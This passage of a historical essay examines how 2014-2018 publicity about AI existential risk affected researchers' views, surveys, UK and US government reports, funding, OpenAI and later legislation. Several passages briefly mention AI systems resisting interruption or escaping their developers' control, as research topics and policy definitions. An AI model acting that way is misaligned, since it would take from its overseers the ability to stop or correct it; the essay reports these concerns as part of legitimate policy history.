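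Those reports angered Max Tegmark, the institute's president. In *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), he complained that ill-informed views were nearly drowning out a sober research agenda, and that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI "without a picture of a gun-toting robot". He also wrote that most of the AI researchers at the closed meeting gave machines a more than 50% chance of matching people at every mental task within the researchers' lifetimes. When someone mentioned the sceptics' claim that people who worry about AI don't understand computers, the AI researchers "laughed hard". But the organisers had chosen the guests, and many of the researchers' colleagues elsewhere would not have laughed.

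### Who counts as an expert

*The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom also published as "The Doomsday Invention", observed that the people who say AI is not a problem "tend to work in" AI. Many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex".

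In September 2016 Etzioni published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in MIT Technology Review. The opening, which Woord's *The Era of AI* reproduces, cites alarming headlines from the Guardian and Newsweek. Etzioni thought comments from Musk and Hawking had fuelled such headlines, but that the work of "one man", Bostrom, had strongly influenced them. He offered a survey as evidence that the people who really knew about AI disagreed.

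AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous questionnaire on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for their long and distinguished records in the field. Its only question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

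Etzioni treated 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he could count 92.5% of the answers as support for his view. But the question measured only when the fellows expected superintelligence. Someone who expects it in 2060 would give the same answer whether they think it will cure every disease or kill everyone. "More than 25 years" also groups someone who expects it in 26 years with someone who expects it in 500. The 20 fellows who answered "never" presumably saw no threat from superintelligence, but the survey doesn't show whether the other 60 saw one.

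Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe made this objection in their reply. Russell had taken the survey and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the best-known people worried about AI as evidence that experts were not worried. They wrote that he could equally have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They also rejected his complaint that gloomy predictions ignore AI's benefits. By that logic, they wrote, nobody should study nuclear meltdowns, because nuclear power stations might provide cheap electricity.

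Dafoe and Russell were less careful with their own figures. They cited an earlier survey in which Bostrom contacted the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That figure combines a disappointing outcome with the end of humanity. According to the World Economic Forum, the average probability of existential catastrophe in the same survey was 8%, and the most probable outcome was "on balance good", at 40%.

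Etzioni's article also quoted an unnamed AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni later apologised to Bostrom, who accepted. Etzioni also added to the published reply that he, Dafoe and Russell all agreed the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. The insult shows that a prominent researcher could still mock the subject's best-known author in print in 2016, but not that the mockery harmed anyone's career. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a sequel at Asilomar to its Puerto Rico meeting (CSER, 2017). The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) reports that Bostrom, Etzioni and LeCun all attended.

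### How publicity may have helped

The coverage may also have made the subject easier to discuss. In May 2015 the technology writer Ramez Naam pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and he quoted researchers who were unworried. Scott Alexander replied that month on Slate Star Codex by listing researchers who took the subject seriously. He included only highly cited professors and respected industry scientists who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or superhuman machines arriving soon.

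He found ten living researchers, and added Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Besides Russell and Legg, the list included Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, known for his work on neural networks. Sutton had told the Puerto Rico conference that superintelligent slaves would become "superintelligent adversaries". Schmidhuber had called Russell's concerns reasonable.

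Alexander recalled that around 2007 people dismissed AI risk because only "random Internet crackpots" believed in it, and that after Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, people dismissed it because no real experts did. His account suggests that the three men made it harder to call the subject a fringe obsession but also gave critics an easy reply, since none of them worked on AI. An article that quoted Russell or Legg first would have been less open to that reply, though fewer people might have read it.

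Two quotations in his list are more informative than the number of names. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, had taken the idea of superhuman AI seriously since 2006, but on his website he described this as "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". Russell reported that senior people who had never expressed concern in public were "privately thinking" that the field needed to take the issue very seriously. Both remarks suggest that worry about reputation discouraged people from speaking publicly, though Russell's also suggests that some had begun to talk, at least to him.

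The list is weak evidence that coverage changed anyone's mind. Davison's interest and Omohundro's 2008 paper on the goals of advanced systems both predated the publicity. The roboticist Hans Moravec, also on the list, welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's heirs, so he could hardly be counted as worried. A list of names also can't show what share of the field agrees. Alexander had accused Naam of picking the same few sceptics as everyone else, but he chose his own names just as deliberately to support the other side, although he was open about this.

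Alexander didn't want readers to see sceptics and worriers as two hostile camps. In his view, both thought a few bright people should start work on the problem and nobody should panic, and they differed mainly over how soon serious preparation had to begin. LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, had said that people should think about even a very unlikely AI uprising and design precautions. Horvitz, another expert whom journalists presented as a sceptic, had told an interviewer that the stakes justified some work on such scenarios even if they were unlikely.

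Researchers could find AI risk respectable and still prefer to work on something else. In a later survey of AI researchers that Slate Star Codex discussed, 63% rated work on badly chosen goals as less valuable at the time than work on other problems in the field, and about 8% rated it as more valuable.

The Cambridge centre's later history fits the idea that publicity did no lasting damage. In 2015 it won a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for a project on extreme technological risks, which included work on how reputation affects science. According to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of university research, the centre organised more than 35 expert workshops and hosted over 60 visitors. It also worked with Bostrom's institute on a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, which a former AAAI president praised. Universities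 write such case studies to claim credit, so this one leaves out failures. But the malicious-use report is a good example of Sandberg's slow method, because it dealt with cybersecurity and propaganda, which few people would find silly.

By 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were warning about extinction, so nobody could say that only outsiders worried. But some critics had moved from ridiculing the idea to questioning its supporters' motives. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price objected that Nature's 2023 editorial had compared talk of AI doom to "a magician's sleight of hand". He also cited a Washington Post article whose sources thought the claims sounded more like religion than research.

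Price answered that in risk management, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Taken alone, this rule would also require governments to study demon summoning, since the harm could in principle be unlimited. Price avoids this by relying on expertise, arguing that when leading scientists in a field warn of a catastrophe, anyone who wants to dismiss them needs very strong grounds. If he is right, the researchers' credibility matters a great deal, because outsiders have little else to help them distinguish AI risk from imaginary dangers.

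The subject's growing respectability doesn't show that the early coverage helped, because AI itself improved enormously over the same years. A researcher who changed their mind about AI risk in 2023 was more likely reacting to the new systems than to a newspaper article from 2014. Publicity could plausibly have brought scattered people together and attracted donors sooner, but nobody can say how the field would have developed without it.

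### What researchers say about the risk now

Three recent surveys of expert opinion seem to give very different results. AI Impacts, a research group that had run similar surveys since 2016, asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals to estimate probabilities. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the results and the complaints about them. A team at University College London asked thousands of researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, and Karanam described the answers in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* for the research programme Responsible AI UK. In 2026 MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presented a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

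| Survey | People | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, in Scientific American | 2,778 AI researchers | The probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Half answered 5% or more |
| University College London, in Karanam | 3,718 AI researchers | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |
| Delphi study, from MIT | 272 experts on AI risk | The probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 from each of 24 risks, without new safeguards | 10% or more for 18 of the 24 |

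The results from AI Impacts and University College London are compatible. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud or fake news, which are already happening.

Dietterich was one of about 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk.

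His objection is fair for the questions that contain the assumption, but the question about extinction, as Scientific American describes it, does not contain it. His refusal points to another problem, which is that only about 14% of the invited researchers took part. If sceptics tend to decline such surveys, the results will overstate concern, though they could understate it if worried researchers are too busy to take part. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered that it was important to know whether most researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that her team had invited more people and covered more conferences than before. The Scientific American headline was stronger than the article's evidence, since the critics quoted had reasons to suspect exaggeration but had not measured it.

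The 3.4% from University College London understates how many researchers worry about losing control of AI, because the team counted the 4.0% of answers about alignment and control separately. Some answers belonged to more than one category, so the combined share is between 4.0% and 7.4%, still less than the 10.6% for malicious use, the most common worry. Karanam calls the result a "clear corrective" to media hype about extinction. It does correct the impression that AI researchers think about little besides extinction, but it can't be used to estimate how many consider extinction possible, because the question was open-ended and asked only about their greatest worry.

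The answers also suggest that researchers still worry about how others see their field. Hype was the main complaint in 5.1% of answers, a larger share than mentioned existential risk, and another 5.4% concerned the public's misunderstanding of AI. One researcher complained that people either overhype AI or treat it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

The Delphi figures, which sound the most alarming, estimate the chance of catastrophe, not extinction. A catastrophe in that study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or something like the collapse of democratic norms. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage. The published probabilities are averages, so a few very high answers can raise them. Even assuming practical and affordable safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five of the risks, including dangerous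 capabilities and the concentration of power.

The Delphi study is poor evidence about AI researchers in general, because MIT chose people who already worked on AI risk, including company risk managers and government policymakers. But it shows how much the idea of an expert on the subject has changed. The panel included staff from the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, neither of which existed when Sandberg expressed his concern about red-eyed robots.

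## What reached governments and funders

*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traces how eminent people's warnings about AI between 2014 and 2018 affected policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos, who studies the sociology of technology, calls people like Hawking and Musk "expanding experts" because they used authority earned in one field to speak about another where their knowledge was questionable. Galanos also claims that AI experts were largely absent from these debates, and recommends that governments include them in policymaking.

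These are separate claims. A prestigious commentator can influence policy by getting officials to discuss a subject, by convincing them that it is dangerous, or by getting them to spend money or make rules. The "debates" could be in newspapers, where AI experts were often missing, or in committee rooms, where clerks record who attended.

### The "Terminator" question in Parliament

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) is the transcript of the first hearing in the committee's inquiry into robotics and AI, held on 24 May 2016. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, began by quoting Musk on "summoning the demon" and his view that AI was probably the biggest threat facing the world. She kept the word "probably", which the BBC had dropped. She then asked Nick Jennings, a computer scientist representing the Royal Society, what he thought was realistic. He answered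 that AI of the kind seen in films was "an extremely long way away".

Another member, Graham Stringer, apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question". He described Skynet and asked whether AI could get out of control in the same way. Rob Buckingham, a roboticist, warned that too much science fiction would distract the committee from jobs and growth. Jennings said that no one in the room would be troubled by such a thing in their lifetime. Philip Nelson, who chaired Britain's research councils, would not rule it out in the distant future, but thought that proper regulation would prevent it. A third member traced the plot to a *Star Trek* film and asked whether engineers could build in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Blackwood eventually thanked the witnesses and brought everyone back from "the apocalyptic abyss".

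The second panel consisted of Richard Moyes, who campaigned against autonomous weapons, and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Blackwood quoted the *Transcendence* article to Moyes, attributing it to "Stephen Hawking and other scientists". Moyes replied that general AI was not his area. Cotton-Barratt responded without mentioning films. He told the committee that AI experts in surveys, on average, gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He thought it was too early to legislate for human-level AI, but that any rules made now should still work if systems became far more capable.

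Experts testified at this hearing, contrary to the claim that they were absent. Stephen Muggleton, a professor at Imperial College London, spoke for the AAAI, the AI researchers' society, and sat beside Jennings. The committee took evidence from twelve people in all, including Michael Osborne, who taught machine learning at Oxford and testified in June. Neither Musk nor Hawking testified, though Blackwood put their warnings to the witnesses. Much of the vocabulary came from the films, but the panel asked about Skynet included two AI researchers.

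One inquiry isn't enough to refute a claim about three jurisdictions over five years, and the claim may still be true of the press. In a later thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) put it more cautiously, writing that "not so many" AI specialists had taken part in the public debates that shaped opinion and policy. Galanos also concludes that governments had come to treat AI as a narrow technical field with little or no connection to the old ambition of replicating intelligence. If so, the people who warned about superintelligence had largely failed to persuade governments.

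### What the reports did with the warning

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its conclusions in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016. The committee said it held the inquiry because it had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy and the government couldn't produce one, a reason unrelated to Hawking.

Early in the report, the committee quotes "Professor Stephen Hawking and others" as saying it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The footnote names Stuart Russell, the only AI specialist among the four people who wrote the quoted article. The report then discusses jobs, testing, bias, privacy and legal liability, and none of its eight conclusions mentions superintelligence.

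The report used more of the existential risk researchers' ideas than Hawking's, though in diluted form. The institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, with two allied organisations, had jointly proposed a commission modelled on Baroness Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, although the innovation charity Nesta had also suggested something similar. In its conclusions, the committee repeated Cotton-Barratt's remark that Britain had "intellectual leadership" in studying the implications of AI. The report also mentions a "kill switch" that DeepMind and Oxford academics were developing to let people interrupt an AI system without the system learning to prevent it. This is Bostrom's premise about shutdown, and the committee's source was a BBC news story.

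The White House released its own report on the same day, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It described an intelligence explosion that could leave humans "extinct at worst", and noted that "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders" had highlighted these fears. A government document is unlikely to show the effect of the publicity much more clearly. The report then advised that such concerns should have "little impact on current policy".

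The officials argued that the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and pay for research on longer-term capabilities. That is sensible if dangerous systems are decades away, as the officials believed, and if methods that work on weak systems also work on strong ones. If either assumption is wrong, justified fears would call for different policies. For example, someone who expects a dangerous system soon might want to restrict who can build it.

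AI researchers complained to the White House about media coverage of AI risk. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from MIRI (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), reproduces extracts from the public comments. The AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of the idea of superintelligence in Bostrom's book, which prominent people from other disciplines had reinforced in the media. Another society of AI researchers objected to coverage of "celebrity non-experts". But the AAAI also called for public money for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". Bostrom's institute suggested four practical research topics, including how to stop a system from taking its objective too literally and how to remove its incentive to resist interruption. The AAAI and Bostrom's institute asked for rather similar research, although they disagreed about superintelligence.

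MIRI called the White House report "very promising", partly because it discussed long-term research and cited one of MIRI's own papers. Barack Obama also thought it prudent to watch for signs that general intelligence was approaching. He had told *Wired* that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk", so Musk could evidently reach the president by means other than newspapers.

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which Eric Horvitz had set up after the Asilomar meeting, published its first report in September 2016. Its panel of specialists found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and contrasted this with "the more fantastic predictions" in the popular press. This finding did not contradict Bostrom, who had not predicted an imminent threat either.

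A legal committee of the European Parliament wrote in a draft report of May 2016 that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and challenge humanity's ability to ensure its own survival. The resolution that the full Parliament adopted in February 2017 kept the possibility that AI could surpass people in the long term but dropped the reference to survival.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) went furthest in rejecting the alarm. It called many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality". The committee had discussed superintelligent machines, but thought the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It had received other advice, including written evidence from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. AI researchers also sent written evidence, including Maja Pantic, who,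 according to Imperial College London's *UK can 'lead way on ethical AI'*, wrote about children's attention spans.

In its response, *Artificial Intelligence?*, the think tank The Entrepreneurs Network complained that the Lords might be missing "the existential risk in the room". The paper named Hawking, Musk and Gates before any AI researcher, which made it easy for a sceptical peer to ignore.

| Document | Mention of the danger | Judgement | Action that bears on it |
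|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford panel, September 2016 | Yes | Not an imminent threat | None aimed at superintelligence |
| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, October 2016 | One quotation from Hawking and others | None | A proposed commission on AI in general |
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Yes, including extinction | Should not drive policy | Research on longer-term capabilities |
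| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, April 2018 | Yes | Real risks are more mundane | A proposed principle that AI should never have autonomous power to hurt or deceive people |

The publicity came before all four reports, since Twitter users had begun to associate AI with existential risk in late 2014. It probably helped make existential risk a subject that public reports on AI had to mention, but there is little sign that it persuaded the people who wrote them.

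### Musk's gift and OpenAI

Private funders acted sooner. Musk announced his $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015, days after the open letter. For comparison, Nelson told the Commons committee that one British research council had invested between £30 million and £40 million in robotics and autonomous systems. But almost nobody had been funding AI safety research, so $10 million was a large sum for that field.

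Newspapers are unlikely to have persuaded Musk to make the gift, since much of what they printed on the subject was his own remarks. He had recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014, and he spoke at the closed conference in Puerto Rico less than two weeks before he announced the gift. The book and the meeting explain the gift better than publicity does. Publicity may still have mattered by making a donation to an odd cause look less eccentric.

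*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) mentions a more cynical reading, in which Musk funded safety research as a "pre-emptive strike" against public hostility that might get in the way of profitable AI. That motive is hard to reconcile with his comparing AI to nuclear weapons, since such comparisons usually alarm the public.

Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others in December 2015. Altman then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a remark that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) still quotes. He recommended Bostrom's book in the same post. In an e-mail to Musk that May, later revealed in litigation, he reasoned that nobody could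 stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first.

Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, which made the prospect of one company controlling advanced AI much more concrete. Technical progress and rivalry therefore explain why OpenAI was founded when it was at least as well as fear does, and the fear seems to have come more from Bostrom's book and private conversation than from the press. Nobody can say whether the engineers who joined would have done so without the previous year's publicity.

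The reaction may have added to the original hazard, as with the extra reactor shutdowns after Three Mile Island. OpenAI, which its founders justified partly by the danger of AI, went on to release ChatGPT and speed up the competition they had worried about. Musk left and later started a rival, xAI. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, he has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen even without him. Altman wrote something similar to him in 2015.

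OpenAI's existence also became an argument against government action. In its 2016 comments to the White House, the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, cited OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity as a sign that private companies were "ahead of the curve", and said that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

### Between the Lords report and the summit

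Researchers on existential risk kept talking to politicians while the press was interested in other things, but their early efforts didn't always convey the intended message. In September 2015, the Cambridge centre held a policy event with the think tank Policy Exchange. The Future of Life Institute's account of the event, *Policy Exchange* (2015), opened with Osborne's suggestion that automation could make a third of British jobs obsolete.

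Later meetings were closer to the subject. In July 2017, Martin Rees chaired a discussion for parliamentarians on how to make AI safe, organised by the cross-party APPG for Future Generations. The group's *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* lists speakers including Bostrom, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, and Edward Felten, who had co-chaired the group of officials behind the White House report. In January 2021, the Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning questioned Simon Beard of the Cambridge centre. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) shows that its members included Rees and Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords inquiry into AI. These meetings did not depend on headlines, and they kept the idea under discussion, which Kingdon thought a proposal needs before a crisis gives it a chance.

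The chance came with ChatGPT in November 2022. Two months later, Osborne returned to the Commons science committee with his Oxford colleague Michael Cohen. *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, reports their warning that AI could "kill everyone". In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction, signed by Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, responded that "scientists and experts" had called on the world to act. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that he presented this as a uniform expert view when AI researchers were deeply divided on it.

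Within months, the British government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair a new AI taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had recently written that companies were racing towards "God-like AI", a phrase that *Taking control* (2023) uses with approval. In November 2023 the government held an international summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, "even catastrophic" harm. Five years earlier, the Lords had called the real risks mundane. The government also turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, with staff to test the most capable models.

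Celebrity warnings alone can't explain that change, because ministers had heard them since 2014 and done little. But now anyone could use a machine that wrote fluent English, and some of the most respected people in AI had become alarmed. These two causes are hard to separate, because Hinton said that the new systems' abilities had changed his mind. Still, officials' words suggest that the scientists themselves had an influence. In 2016 the White House referred to "industry leaders", whereas *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes an American policymaker who named Hinton and added, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that". A bipartisan group of four senators went further than the officials of 2016, recommending an analysis of how likely general AI was and how dangerous it would be, with a policy framework based on the results.

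In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos describes Hinton taking up the role of commentator on existential risk that Hawking and Musk had played between 2014 and 2018. But unlike them, Hinton made his reputation in AI. His knowledge of neural networks doesn't make him an authority on how societies would respond, but his knowledge of AI is not in doubt.

Several people from the earlier coverage reappeared. Musk attended the Bletchley summit, and the prime minister interviewed him on stage. Years after Hawking's death, the chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened a hearing on AI by asking whether to face the future with "apocalyptic apprehension" and quoting Hawking. The senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of the summit, include Hinton and Russell, but also earlier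 sceptics and critics such as Thomas Dietterich and Nick Jennings. Jennings had reassured Stringer about Skynet. Advisers need not agree with everything in a report, so this doesn't show that Dietterich or Jennings changed his mind.

The arguments changed less than the people making them. In 2016, Cotton-Barratt argued that the stakes justify preparation even when the date is uncertain, and the case for the safety institute is much the same. The main addition was misuse. American senators in 2024 were worried about people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, which could happen even if the AI had no goals of its own.

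### From warnings to legislation

American states, starting with California, turned some of this into legislation. A 2024 California bill would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. A narrower law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and its definition of such risks includes a model escaping its developer's control, an idea British MPs had earlier discussed by referring to Skynet.

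Companies and investors also began to pay for election campaigns on both sides. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have backed Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The products and money of the 2020s did more to bring about these campaigns than newspaper coverage in 2014 did.

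### Does extinction serve the industry?

Some critics think AI companies benefit from fear of AI. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. When American cigarette makers faced evidence of harm in 1953, they asked for more research. He argues that AI executives have a new approach, which is to talk up a spectacular future danger. This makes discrimination and deepfakes look small, he says, and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

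As evidence, he cites a March 2023 letter in which Musk and other executives called for a pause in new language models, though none of them then observed it. He also cites European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who repeated the extinction statement in a speech that September and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. He doubts there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that the companies noticed the story's power and used it.

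Some of his history is wrong. He writes that US government documents from 2016 never listed societal collapse among AI's risks, but the White House report described human extinction, though only to set it aside. He also credits the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but did not publish it. His account of von der Leyen shows that one event followed another, but not that the first caused the second. The AI Act passed in 2024 did place binding duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models.

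The charge is harder to answer when it doesn't assume that anyone is scheming. *Making AI Inevitable* observes that political leaders often defer to a community of AI experts in which computer scientists, company heads and think-tank researchers overlap. If a danger is so technical that only the people who build the technology understand it, governments will invite those people to help write the rules, whether or not they are sincere. The experiments on distraction don't address this, because they tested the public, not officials.

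The best reply is that the industry has never agreed on the message. Bostrom published his paperclip example twelve years before OpenAI existed. In 2016, when the White House asked for comments, the US Chamber of Commerce dismissed "hypothetical fears of rogue AI" as a misunderstanding. According to The Living Library, in 2023 Yann LeCun of Meta called the warnings "preposterously ridiculous" and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called them "an absurd use of our time". The warnings also caused problems for the companies. OpenAI's chief executive signed the statement on extinction, and a year later OpenAI opposed a bill about catastrophic harm.

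That last fact also fits the charge, since a company might like to discuss extinction only as long as nobody legislates against it. In any case, motives are a poor guide to whether a danger is real. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention* takes the companies at their word, noting that several have publicly said they intend to build superintelligence. If a company announces such a plan and calls it dangerous, a government has reason to look into it, even if the company is exaggerating to impress investors. Kayser-Bril's charge is most convincing when executives warn of extinction and then offer voluntary rules, and least convincing for Hinton, who gave up his job at Google before he signed.
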